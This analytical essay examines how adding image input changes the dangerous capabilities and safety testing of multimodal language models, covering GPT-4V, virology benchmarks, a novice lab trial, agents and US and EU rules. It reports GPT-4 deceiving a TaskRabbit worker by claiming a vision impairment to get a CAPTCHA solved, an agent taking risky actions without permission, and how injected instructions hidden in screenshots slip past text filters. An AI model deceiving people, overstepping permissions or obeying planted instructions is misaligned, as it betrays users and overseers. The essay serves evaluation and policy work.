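A dangerous capability is an ability that could let a model, or a person using it, cause severe harm. Developers usually define each one by a threshold. Anthropic, for example, asks whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to create, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

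The added contribution of images is the difference that image input makes to success at a dangerous task when the model, the user and the task stay the same. The image gain described earlier is the same comparison for accuracy on a test.

Most studies of dangerous capability measure something else, called uplift:

uplift = P(success | with the model) − P(success | without the model)

A model can provide large uplift without images contributing anything, if all the useful help comes as text. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, and other studies compare a model with an ordinary internet search. Neither comparison isolates the effect of images, which would require a comparison group using the same model without image input.

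### The assessment GPT-4V inherited

OpenAI addressed this question in a footnote to GPT-4V's system card. It had already examined GPT-4 for CBRN risks, weapons development, "system interaction" and emergent properties such as self-replication (a model making working copies of itself). According to the footnote, GPT-4V "inherits the assessment in those areas", and OpenAI did not make them a key focus because image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories".

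The footnote gives one reason and a conclusion. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4 with text was sound.
2. GPT-4V has the same knowledge and reasoning ability as GPT-4.
3. Pictures do not help with any step that limits what a person or a model could do in these areas.

The second premise is reasonable, because GPT-4 is the technology behind GPT-4V and the two had the same training process. The third matters most, and it could be true for two reasons. Pictures might be irrelevant to the work because a user can type everything the model needs to know, or they might be relevant but GPT-4V might read them too badly to help. The first reason would also apply to later models, but the second would stop applying once a model could read the pictures well enough to help.

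The system card's evidence mostly supports the second reason. Red-teamers found that GPT-4V misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from pictures of their chemical structures. It identified some toxic mushrooms correctly, but only occasionally. It also gave information on making a dangerous synthetic opioid, but errors made the information less useful. OpenAI concluded that nobody should rely on the model to identify dangerous compounds or foods.

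Errors of this kind make misuse harder. If a plan has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, the whole plan is right only about 35% of the time. An expert could correct the mistakes, but also needs less help. The same errors make accidents more likely, since a forager who trusts a wrong answer about a mushroom could die.

Other findings suggest that image input does add to dangerous capabilities. Red-teamers noted that GPT-4V could extract complex information from specialised images in scientific publications, and could sometimes assess the claims of recent papers. OpenAI described the model's scientific proficiency as "imperfect but increased", and the conclusion of its system card mentions "capability jumps" in high-risk domains such as medicine and science. It is hard to tell how much image input contributed, because the card reports no test of the same dangerous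 task with and without images.

Typed descriptions may not always be able to replace pictures. When an experiment fails, an expert can describe the relevant signs in words, but a novice may not know which signs are relevant. A photograph could show them anyway. Images might therefore help users with little training the most, the group Anthropic's threshold concerns.

The footnote's claim was plausible for GPT-4V in chemistry and biology, because the model often misread scientific images. But the evidence for the claim was expert judgment and a few chosen examples, and OpenAI had looked less closely at these areas because it expected images to make no difference there.

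In the GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, OpenAI reported that it had evaluated the model's text and vision capabilities and found no risks beyond those in the GPT-4 and GPT-4V cards. For CBRN risks, the GPT-4V card had itself referred back to GPT-4.

OpenAI says its main tests of GPT-4o's dangerous capabilities used text, except for one on persuasion that also covered audio. In the biological test, it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, from GPT-4o or from a research version trained not to refuse. It rated the biological risk as low. On a separate set of troubleshooting questions, the model's most common answer in ten attempts was right 69% of the time.

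OpenAI's red-teamers found that GPT-4o could sometimes interpret contamination in a picture of bacterial growth, or recognise a protein family from an image of its structure. It often made mistakes when copying scientific terms and genetic sequences, and when reading figures with several panels. The model had begun to do some unreliable visual troubleshooting, a skill that a text-only biology test could not measure.

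### Virology questions with and without pictures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which appeared in 2025, covers practical laboratory methods and failed experiments in virology. It excludes explicitly hazardous material, but the knowledge it tests could serve harmful as well as medical purposes. OpenAI's system cards have also included a multimodal virology troubleshooting test, and Anthropic lists one among its biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6.

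A total score on such a test, as on the image benchmarks of 2023, combines knowledge of the subject with skill at reading photographs. Separating the two would require a second run without the pictures.

Reflection AI develops open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results from VCT-V2, the July 2026 version of the test. Of the test's 279 questions, 172 require images. Reflection AI left those out and ran its model Beam and 12 other open models on the remaining 107.

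Each question presents four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and none of the others. Someone choosing at random would get a question with four statements right about once in 16 attempts, and one with ten statements about once in 1,024. The results on the text-only questions were:

| | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 21.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% |
| Beam | 52.0% |
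| Inkling 1T | 55.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |

The scoring rule magnifies the lead over experts, because a whole question counts as wrong if one statement is misjudged, much as a whole picture counts as wrong after one mistake in ContraSense. If a question has six statements and mistakes are independent, the experts' 21.1% corresponds to judging about 77% of statements correctly and Beam's 52% to about 90%, which is still a clear advantage. The differences between the four models are much less certain, because a score near 50% on 107 questions has a standard error of almost five points.

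These results show that current models can outperform experts on practical virology questions without any pictures, so images are not necessary for a high level of this kind of knowledge. This partly supports OpenAI's reasoning in 2023. But the results do not cover the other 172 questions. Comparing a model's scores on the two groups of questions would not help either, because one group may be harder, as with the radiology exam. Reflection AI warns against treating the text-only score as a result for the complete test.

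The rest of Reflection AI's tests of biological knowledge also used only text. They include 100 questions on human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, above the reference score of 31% for human experts. Reflection AI still rated Beam's effect on biological risk as limited. It also notes that the virology test does not directly assess whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory.

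A text-only assessment may also go out of date even if the original developer changes nothing. Other people can train an open-weight language model to accept images, much as Liu and colleagues did when they built LLaVA from existing parts. Someone would then need to assess whether image input adds to the new model's dangerous capabilities, a question OpenAI settled for its own model in a footnote.

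### Reading figures from biology papers

Reading the figures in biology papers, the skill that LAB-Bench FigQA tests with multiple-choice questions, is ordinary scientific work, but someone trying to repeat a dangerous experiment would also need to do it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported these scores:

| | Without tools | With a tool for cropping images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.6% | 69.4% |
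| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 78.3% |

Human experts scored 77%. Anthropic presented Opus 4.6 as having surpassed them, although its 1.3-point margin was only about two questions out of 181. Three months later, Opus 4.8 scored higher than the experts even without tools.

This is good evidence against one of the two possible reasons for the 2023 claim. A current model reads scientific figures about as well as a human expert, at least when it chooses from a list of answers, so OpenAI could no longer dismiss the risk because models misread such images. However, the scores do not measure how much the figures helped, because Anthropic supplied them in both conditions. A text-only run would show how many questions the model could answer from general knowledge of biology.

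Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, replaced the multiple-choice questions with new ones that require the model to write its own answer. They asked the question writers to make sure that only the figure, and not the text of the paper, contained the answer. FigQA2, as they call the new test, has 101 questions in each of three versions:

- In the image version, the model receives the figure.
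- In the paper version, it receives the whole paper as a PDF and has to find the figure.
- In the retrieval version, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well.

Scores fell from the first version to the second, and again to the third. Models are evidently better at reading a figure than at finding the right one. Search tools might therefore help someone with a harmful project more than further improvements in vision would.

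The retrieval version could also help check how much images contribute. Laurent and colleagues tested models with and without tools, and a model that has neither the figure nor a search tool has to answer from memory. The difference between its score and the score in the image version would estimate the figure's contribution only roughly, because a model may behave differently when it has to look for a source than when it has a figure in front of it. Laurent and colleagues used the versions to study retrieval and did not present them as a measure of what images contribute.

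### Novices in a laboratory

Even a perfect answer to a written question may not help someone with no laboratory experience do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices in the laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completion of three of them: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

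| Outcome | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome, four against five. The cell-culture result favoured the language models but fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in the full group (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the five tasks, they estimated that access to a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because completion rates were low, the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect on the main outcome.

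Participants in the language-model group could submit images. They had smartphones as well as laptops, and the training before the trial covered vision tools. About 60% uploaded at least one image. People who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52), where 1 means no association.

This is weak evidence about what images contribute, because Hong and colleagues did not randomly assign who uploaded them. Participants may have sent more photographs because their cells were dying, which would hide any benefit, or because they were more diligent, which would exaggerate it. Everyone in the language-model group had both text and images, so the trial measured only the combined uplift.

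A better design would have a third group with the same models and no image uploads, but it would need many more people. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ between two groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the average success rate. If images raised success at cell culture from 69% to 79%, the trial would need about 300 people in each of the two groups. Those two groups alone would be about four times the size of the whole 2026 trial.

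The participants' difficulties suggest that image input might matter more for cell culture than for molecular cloning. In cloning, the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, which a photograph would not have fixed. Cell culture depends more on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The visual help they valued most was a demonstration of what to do, which a model that accepts images but answers in text cannot provide.

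The participants used models available in June 2025 and newer ones that became available in August, during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, which would normally block some biological questions, so such blocking does not explain the small effect. Newer models read figures better and may help more, but FigQA scores alone cannot show that a novice would succeed more often in the lab.

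### CAPTCHAs and screens

Vision can also change what a model can do by itself. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle, often of distorted letters or small photographs, that websites use to tell people from programs. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. A model with good enough vision could solve the CAPTCHA without the worker.

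OpenAI tested GPT-4V on public collections of CAPTCHAs. It treated the result as a measure of visual reasoning and a security concern, because a model that solves CAPTCHAs can get past barriers against bots and use systems designed for people. OpenAI also searched a sample of early testers' requests for phrases such as "solve this puzzle" to see how often people asked for this. It did not publish the model's accuracy or the number of such requests.

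OpenAI's accuracy tests were multiple-choice, which makes them easier than a real CAPTCHA. A model that reads each distorted character correctly 90% of the time would solve a five-character puzzle about 59% of the time. But moderate accuracy can be enough to defeat a CAPTCHA, because websites usually let visitors try again. With a fresh puzzle each time, the same model would succeed at least once in three attempts 93% of the time.

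This evaluation is hard to reconcile with the footnote, which lists system interaction among the areas that images do not meaningfully alter. OpenAI may have meant something narrower by that term, or it may have found GPT-4V too weak at CAPTCHAs to matter, but readers cannot tell which without the scores. As a general claim about models, the footnote is least convincing about system interaction, because most computer programs have graphical interfaces.

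An agent is a model that acts through software instead of only answering questions. One that uses a computer by sight works in a loop:

1. A program takes a screenshot and passes it to the model as an image.
2. The model writes an action as text, such as a click at a certain position or some words to type.
3. The program carries out the action.
4. The program takes a new screenshot, and the loop repeats until the model declares the task finished.

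A text-only model can also act on a computer. It can write commands, call other programs through their APIs, or read a web page's DOM, the structured description a browser uses to draw the page. Vision matters most when none of these is available, as with an old program that has only windows and buttons. It also lets a developer connect one model to many programs without building a separate link to each.

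Hacking needs less vision, because program code and command lines are already text. OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 hacking challenges using Linux without a graphical display. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity by September 2026. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. These skills mainly involve code, so they are weak evidence that image input makes a model dangerous.

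### How often agents finish a task

WebArena is a benchmark in which agents do realistic tasks on copies of websites, such as shops and content-management systems. Anthropic gave its models both screenshots and the DOM, and averaged five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.0% of the tasks, compared with 65.3% for Opus 4.5 and 53.1% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. WebTactix, a system that combines several agents, had the best result in Anthropic's comparison, at 74.3%.

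The models had the DOM as well as the screenshots, so these scores do not show what vision added. The natural comparison would be scores on the same tasks with the DOM alone. Anthropic changed the model that grades some of the answers and rewrote its instructions, so small differences from scores published elsewhere may come from the grading.

A score for finished tasks also differs from a score that gives credit for partial progress. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and the first mistake ends the attempt. The agent will finish the task 36% of the time but complete 61% of the steps on average. It would therefore be wrong to compare one agent's partial-credit score with another's rate of finished tasks.

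OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o could set up copies of language models and acquire computing resources. The model completed some of the steps but none of the tasks in 100 trials. The laboratory trial had a similar pattern. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step in the language-model group than in the other group, but hardly anyone in either group finished all the core tasks.

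The rate of finished tasks is a better guide than partial progress to what a model can do without help. Partial progress still matters in assessing danger when a person could complete the remaining steps, or when an unfinished attempt is itself harmful, as when an agent deletes files and then gets stuck. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions in computer-use settings without first asking the user's permission, but did not consider the problem serious enough to affect the release.

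### Instructions hidden on the screen

An agent that reads a screen also reads whatever other people have put there. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in a web page, document or image, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. The danger depends on what the agent can do. A model that only describes a page might give a wrong description, but one with access to the user's email could send a message.

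Pictures make this harder to prevent. A filter that searches the text of a web page will miss words that appear only in an image, and the filters described earlier for uploaded images work only if they also run on every screenshot. The model receives the page the user requested and the hidden instruction together, in the same image tokens. It therefore has to learn to treat text on a screen as information about the task and not let that text change the task.

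Developers now train and test models for resistance to prompt injection. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 separately in coding, computer use and browsing against attackers who adapted their methods to the model. Reflection AI hired an outside company, Gray Swan, to test Beam, and ran a public competition that rewarded successful attacks. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol", and says it is less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office settings.

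OpenAI's overview gives no rates to support these comparisons. A model could be called significantly more robust if successful attacks fell from 20% to 10% or from 1% to 0.1%, but a 10% rate would leave an agent unsafe to use with a bank account. The overview also doesn't separate instructions that arrived as text from those that arrived in a picture, so the improvement may be smaller for an agent that works mainly from screenshots.

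## What must be checked when a model gains a new kind of input

A developer that adds image input to a language model has to decide which test results from the text version still hold and which tests to run again with pictures. A safety assessment covers an input type for a given risk only if the assessors tested that risk with inputs of that type. For example, OpenAI's tests with screenshots of disallowed requests covered writing inside pictures, but not photographs of extremist emblems.

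Coverage does not measure safety, since a model may fail badly in an area that testers covered thoroughly and may be harmless in one they never tested. Coverage also applies to only one version of a model, so if the next version reads pictures better, testers must test again what it does with them.

### The argument for a new assessment

The case for testing each new modality can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

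1. A test result is evidence about inputs similar to those in the test.
2. A new modality lets users send inputs unlike any in the earlier tests.
3. A model may behave differently, or be able to do more, when the same content reaches it in a new form.
4. Some of these differences affect risks that the developer has undertaken to control.
5. Therefore, the developer should test those risks with the new inputs, or give good evidence that the old results still hold.

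A new modality brings unfamiliar inputs almost by definition. Even a screenshot of an old text request reaches the language model as image tokens instead of word tokens.

Experiments support the claim that a model may behave differently with images than with text. Gulati and Raval's lightly retrained model seemed almost harmless when tested on text but not when tested with images, and GPT-4V sometimes praised hateful figures when it received only their picture. The next model may not have the same weakness, but its developer can't tell from text results alone.

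*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a survey of published safety tests, argues that multimodal models bring no new broad areas of risk, but that known risks such as misinformation and malicious use can take new forms. In the survey's example, the caption "these smell bad" is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. A developer can therefore keep its old list of risks but needs new tests for them.

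In October 2023, few such tests were available to reuse. Of the evaluations the survey collected, 75% assessed text output. Of 83 evaluations of unfair or abusive portrayals of social groups, 60 covered text only. Four evaluations in the whole collection covered audio, and none covered video. However, these figures classify evaluations by the model's output, not its input. The survey would count a test in which GPT-4V answered a question about a photograph in words as a text evaluation, so it cannot show how many evaluations used image input.

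### Objections

One objection is that much safety training carries over to a new kind of input by itself. OpenAI found good evidence of this when it added speech to GPT-4o in 2024. It used a text-to-speech program to turn existing safety tests into audio. OpenAI reports that 95% of the model's replies to the text version were not unsafe, against 93% for audio, and that the model avoided over-refusal about equally often in both.

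This result supports carry-over, but OpenAI had to run the audio tests to get it. The small rise in unsafe replies, from about 5% to about 7% of the test, may still matter. The synthetic speech was also cleaner than a recording from a busy street, and OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes and poor recordings weakened the model's safeguards. Image tests that use sharp screenshots have the same limitation, since users may photograph a crumpled, handwritten note.

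A new kind of input may also leave the most serious risks unchanged, as OpenAI argued for GPT-4V in the footnote on inherited assessments. Such a claim can become false as models get better at reading pictures. A small comparison, such as 50 laboratory problems with and without their figures, would test it directly.

A more practical difficulty is the number of combinations. With m input types, the number of ways to use one or more of them in a message is

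combinations = 2ᵐ − 1

Text, images, audio and video make 15 combinations, counting each input alone. Testing each combination in eight areas of risk would take 120 tests, and more if the order of the inputs is considered. Nobody could do all of this thoroughly, so developers have to choose tests carefully. They can still learn a good deal from a sample, as they do with text, where testing every possible sentence is also impossible. The burden is heavier for small developers. A university group that adds image input in a day, as the LLaVA group did, may be unable to pay for months of expert testing.

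### Choosing among 40 tests

Suppose a developer has tested eight areas of risk on text alone. These tests form one column of eight cells in a grid. Image input adds three columns for the cases described earlier: a risky picture, risky words in a picture, and a picture and text that are risky only together. Messages with several pictures, such as an agent's successive screenshots, need their own column because the number or order of the pictures may matter.

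The grid now has 8 × 5 = 40 cells. A tester can rank them with a rough formula:

priority = P(result differs from text) × harm if it differs / cost of the test

For instance, the tester might expect a 30% chance of a different result for pictures of hate symbols and a 5% chance for sexual material spread over several pictures. If the two tests cost the same and the potential harms are equal, the hate symbol test has six times the priority.

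One possible plan for a chat assistant that can also operate a computer is:

| Risk | Text alone | Picture | Words in picture | Picture and text together | Several pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit advice | Repeat | Screen | Full | Full | Screen |
| Self-harm | Repeat | Screen | Screen | Full | Screen |
| Sexual or violent material | Repeat | Full | Screen | Screen | Reason |
| Hate and extremism | Repeat | Full | Screen | Full | Screen |
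| Identifying or locating people | Repeat | Full | Screen | Screen | Full |
| Disinformation | Repeat | Screen | Reason | Full | Screen |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Repeat | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Cyberattack and autonomous action | Repeat | Screen | Full | Screen | Full |

"Repeat" means running the old test again, because training on images may have changed how the model handles text. "Full" means at least 300 requests, or a study with experts if requests alone would not settle the question. "Screen" means 30 requests. "Reason" means the tester writes down why no separate test is needed, so others can disagree.

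The sample sizes come from the earlier formulas. If a model handles 300 random requests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. If it handles only 30 without a failure, the rate is probably below about 10%. A sample of 30 has a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure if the true rate is 10%, but only a 26% chance if it is 1%. Screening is too weak for weapons, where one useful answer could be disastrous, so the plan uses full tests for that whole row.

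The plan calls for full tests in 15 of the 32 new cells and screens in another 15. At the minimum sizes, these require 4,950 requests, about half the 9,600 needed for full tests in all 32. The tester should extend any screen that finds a failure.

Where possible, the tester should write one request and convert it into several input types, keeping the meaning the same. Requests with several pictures need extra care because the order of the pictures can affect the answer. When red-teamers swapped two flags, GPT-4V changed its advice on which state to move to. Two pictures can be ordered in two ways, but four can be ordered in 24 and six in 720, so the tester would have to draw a random sample of the orders.

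### How OpenAI staged access to GPT-4V

OpenAI had some of these results before GPT-4V's release because it gave access to one group after another. Training finished in 2022. Be My Eyes began its pilot in March 2023 with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers and had 16,000 by September. Over three months, OpenAI also gave access to more than a thousand other early users, whom it called alpha testers. Outside experts red-teamed the model, and OpenAI ran its own automatic tests. Each source of evidence had different strengths:

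| Source | What it could reveal | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Be My Eyes testers | Errors that spoil everyday descriptions | Deliberate misuse, and errors a blind user cannot notice |
| Alpha testers | What people ask about their pictures | Requests that become common only after release |
| Expert red-teamers | Failures that take skill to find | How often those failures happen |
| Automatic tests | Failure rates on a fixed set | Requests unlike those in the set |

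The size of a pilot group affects which errors are likely to occur. In September, 16,000 people requested about 25,000 descriptions a day, or roughly 1.6 each. At that rate, a pilot with 200 people would have produced about 44,000 descriptions in 20 weeks. An error that occurs once in 100,000 descriptions would have had about a one-in-three chance of occurring in that smaller pilot. In the larger one, it would have occurred about every four days, though someone would still have had to notice it.

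OpenAI learned what people wanted from the feature by studying the alpha testers' traffic. It sampled requests from July and August to study person identification, medical advice and CAPTCHAs. It also paid particular attention to images of children, biased replies, and attempts to infer someone's mood or health. OpenAI used the findings from this staged release to revise its tests and safeguards.

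The company focused its red-teaming on six areas: scientific proficiency, medical advice, stereotyping, disinformation, hateful content and weaknesses specific to images. It thanks 25 testers by name and adds that taking part does not mean they endorse the release.

The main weakness of the process is that outsiders cannot tell what results would have stopped the release. The system card mentions an internal target only for the screenshots of disallowed requests, which OpenAI wanted the model to refuse 100% of the time. It gives no maximum rate for invented menu items or wrong medical findings. The public may also have been using GPT-4's vision through Bing Chat while OpenAI was still studying its alpha testers.

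OpenAI later staged the red-teaming of GPT-4o partly by modality. More than 100 outside red-teamers worked in four phases:

| Phase | Red-teamers | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio and text | Audio and text |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images and text | Audio and text |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images and text | Audio, images and text |
| 4 | 65 | Live audio and video, in the iPhone app | Audio |

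Adding one input type at a time helps testers trace a new failure. If a fault first appears in the second phase, image input is an obvious possible cause, but not the only one, because OpenAI was also changing the model and its safeguards between phases.

### What outsiders could check in 2023

OpenAI published the system card on the day it announced the ChatGPT feature, so most outside researchers had no chance to examine its claims before the launch. For about the next six weeks, their main way to test GPT-4V was to upload pictures to ChatGPT. At two minutes per question, a set of 656 items like the one Wu and colleagues built would take about 22 hours, and MMMU's 10,500 test questions would take 350 hours.

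ChatGPT subscribers could check individual claims about the model. They could upload a family photograph to see whether the model refused to describe faces, or a diagram to see whether it merged labels. Measuring a refusal rate was much harder, and they could not tell from a reply whether the model or a separate filter had refused.

The API made large-scale testing practical in November. At OpenAI's price that month, sending 30 pictures for each of the 32 new cells in the grid would have cost about $7, plus the charge for text. Grading the replies would have taken far more effort than sending the requests.

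But the API did not let outsiders check OpenAI's figures. They did not have the requests behind the 97.2% refusal rate, or the version of the model from before the extra safety training. They could only write similar requests and test the released system. A different result would not have shown that OpenAI was wrong, because the requests would have been different too.

Google disclosed less when it added image input to Bard in July, because it did not explain the role of Google Lens. If Lens passed only text to Bard's language model, many existing text safeguards could have checked that text. If the model received image tokens, it needed the kinds of test in the grid. Users could not tell from Bard's replies which design Google had chosen.

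The first version of Gemini in Bard, released in December, accepted only text, so Bard users couldn't check the image abilities Google had announced. OpenAI had also announced image input long before most people could try it, but it had published a detailed account of the tests and some of the failures by the time ordinary users got GPT-4V.

### Commitments and laws in the United States

GPT-4V came out two months after leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, made safety commitments to the American government. The commitments called for internal and external red-teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits that scope to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and names GPT-4 as part of the frontier.

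Adding image input does not clearly bring a model within the scope of the commitments. GPT-4V could do things that the text version could not, so one could call it more powerful. But it was GPT-4 with one more kind of input, and the word "overall" suggests a broader improvement. That July, CNAS (2023), a research institute in Washington, pointed out that the commitments left out any system no more capable than GPT-4.

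A second group of companies made similar promises in September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) compares their new models with each company's own most advanced one, an easier standard to exceed. A company that added image input to its existing model could still argue that the model was not more powerful overall.

The July commitments also list areas that deserve special attention in red-teaming, including chemical, biological and radiological risks, the effects of system interaction, and self-replication. OpenAI carried over GPT-4's assessment to GPT-4V in almost the same areas. GPT-4V was probably out of scope, so the overlap doesn't mean that OpenAI broke its promise. But a voluntary promise about new models had little effect on a major feature added to an existing model.

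President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five weeks after GPT-4V's release. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government, with an interim threshold for general models of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Adding a new kind of input to a model did not by itself trigger this requirement. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

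Thresholds of this kind are insensitive to image input because adding it can take so little computing power. LLaVA-1.5's training took about a day on eight A100 processors. Each can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, which gives

8 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about two millionths of the order's threshold. The calculation leaves out the earlier training of the encoder and the language model. A large company would probably do much more training on images, but a model near the threshold could still gain vision with hardly any change in its total training compute.

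The most relevant state law in force is *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It requires a developer to publish a report before or while deploying a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, the report must also summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk.

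The developer largely decides whether image input is a substantial modification. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to require a new report. It could state there that a new input type always counts, but the law doesn't require it to.

The report must list "the modalities of output supported by the frontier model", but it does not have to list inputs. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also mentions only output. GPT-4 wrote text before and after it gained vision, so the entry would have been "text" both times. The developer might mention images under intended uses, but a reader could not rely on that.

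The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, certain unsupervised crimes or loss of control. Stalking and wrong diagnoses, which image input could make more likely, would normally fall outside that definition.

The law might not have applied at the start of a staged release like GPT-4V's. Giving someone a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment, so red-teamers' access would probably be exempt. Be My Eyes is harder to classify because its 16,000 testers were both evaluating the model and using it in daily life.

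### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act gives more weight to inputs. It classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if its reach significantly affects the European market. Developers must evaluate such models, including with adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

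One of those grounds is the kind of data the model handles. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces part of the Act's explanatory text, lists "its input and output modalities" alongside the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Gaining image input could therefore help bring a model under the stricter duties, but not automatically, because the Commission has to make an overall assessment.

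Input type matters less to whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*, the Commission first looks at whether training took more than 10²³ operations and whether the model can produce text, images, video or audio. A language model that gains vision but still answers in text would get the same result as before.

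The Act deals with inputs most directly in its documentation requirements. A developer must give companies that build on its model "the modality (e.g. text, image) and format of inputs and outputs", in the words of the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, and must keep this information up to date. Adding image input therefore requires a new entry even if the developer believes no risk has changed. A hospital's software supplier would learn from the entry that the model now accepts scans, but not how often the model puts a tumour on the wrong side.

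The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, includes a form for meeting this duty. The *Model Documentation Form* covers all general-purpose models and has boxes for text, image, audio and video inputs, with space for the maximum size of each. Under a separate chapter on safety and security, signatories should update their report on a model with systemic risk when a material change, for example in its capabilities, undermines the case that its risks are acceptable.

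Adding image input could be such a change. The developer would have to consider whether vision affects the risks in its report, and a good reason to think it doesn't might be enough. The argument for a new assessment leads to a similar conclusion, that evidence can take the place of a complete new set of tests. But the chapter is mainly about systemic risks, so it gives developers much less reason than the argument does to test whether a model will name a stranger.

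### What developers report about images in 2026

OpenAI's account of GPT-4V was 18 pages long and dealt almost entirely with images. The "Vision" section of its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is three sentences and a table. OpenAI also published seven headline points about the safety of the launch, none of which mentions images.

A shorter account is partly justified. In 2023, OpenAI was adding a new kind of input to a model it had already assessed. By 2026, image input was familiar and the model was new, so repeating an established test was a sensible way to check whether anything had become worse. But a repeated test can detect only the kinds of failure its designers had in mind. A new model may also be much better at reading figures or working out where a photograph was taken, which could make an earlier finding of low risk out of date.

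The Vision section covers only a small part of the grid. Its tests use disallowed requests that combine text and images. The four categories OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol belong to three rows and one column of the grid, so they fill at most three of the 32 new cells. The section describes no test of identifying people, working out where photographs were taken or interpreting laboratory pictures.

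Tests reported elsewhere in a system card can fill more cells of the grid if the developer explains which inputs it used. For instance, OpenAI reports that the rate of resisting hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, which means successful attacks fell from about 38 to about two per 1,000 queries. OpenAI describes the attacks as malicious instructions in third-party content but does not say whether any were in pictures, so readers cannot tell which cell the result fills.

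The GPT-4o card has a similar problem. An early footnote describes most of the dangerous-capability tests and the outside assessments as focused on text and vision. A later section describes the dangerous-capability tests as covering text, with audio added only for persuasion. Readers can't tell from these descriptions whether a particular test included an image.

A developer could remove this uncertainty with a table of risks by input type. Each cell would give the number of requests, the failure rate, and whether filters were running, or explain why no test was done. The table would fill about a page and need not reveal any dangerous request.

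Developers can also update a model's card after launch. OpenAI revised the Astra card several times in September 2026, correcting some health results and adding an appendix on always-on agents that use the model. It could add a similar appendix whenever an existing model gains a new kind of input.

Outside evaluators can now use an API to test released models on image input at scale, and they can send the same request as text and as a picture. As in 2023, they usually cannot get the developer's private test questions or turn off the developer's filters.

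Developers give selected organisations more direct roles. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan to test Astra's resistance to hidden instructions. In 2024, it worked with two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, on GPT-4o. METR gave an agent based on the model 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general research and computer use. Apollo Research tested whether the model could reason about itself and about other people's beliefs. Both assessments took place after OpenAI had publicly released the version that answered only in text, so neither could have affected the decision to release that version.

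California now requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but not to state which kinds of input the evaluators used. A company could therefore report an independent assessment of a vision-language model without revealing that the evaluators had tested only its text input.
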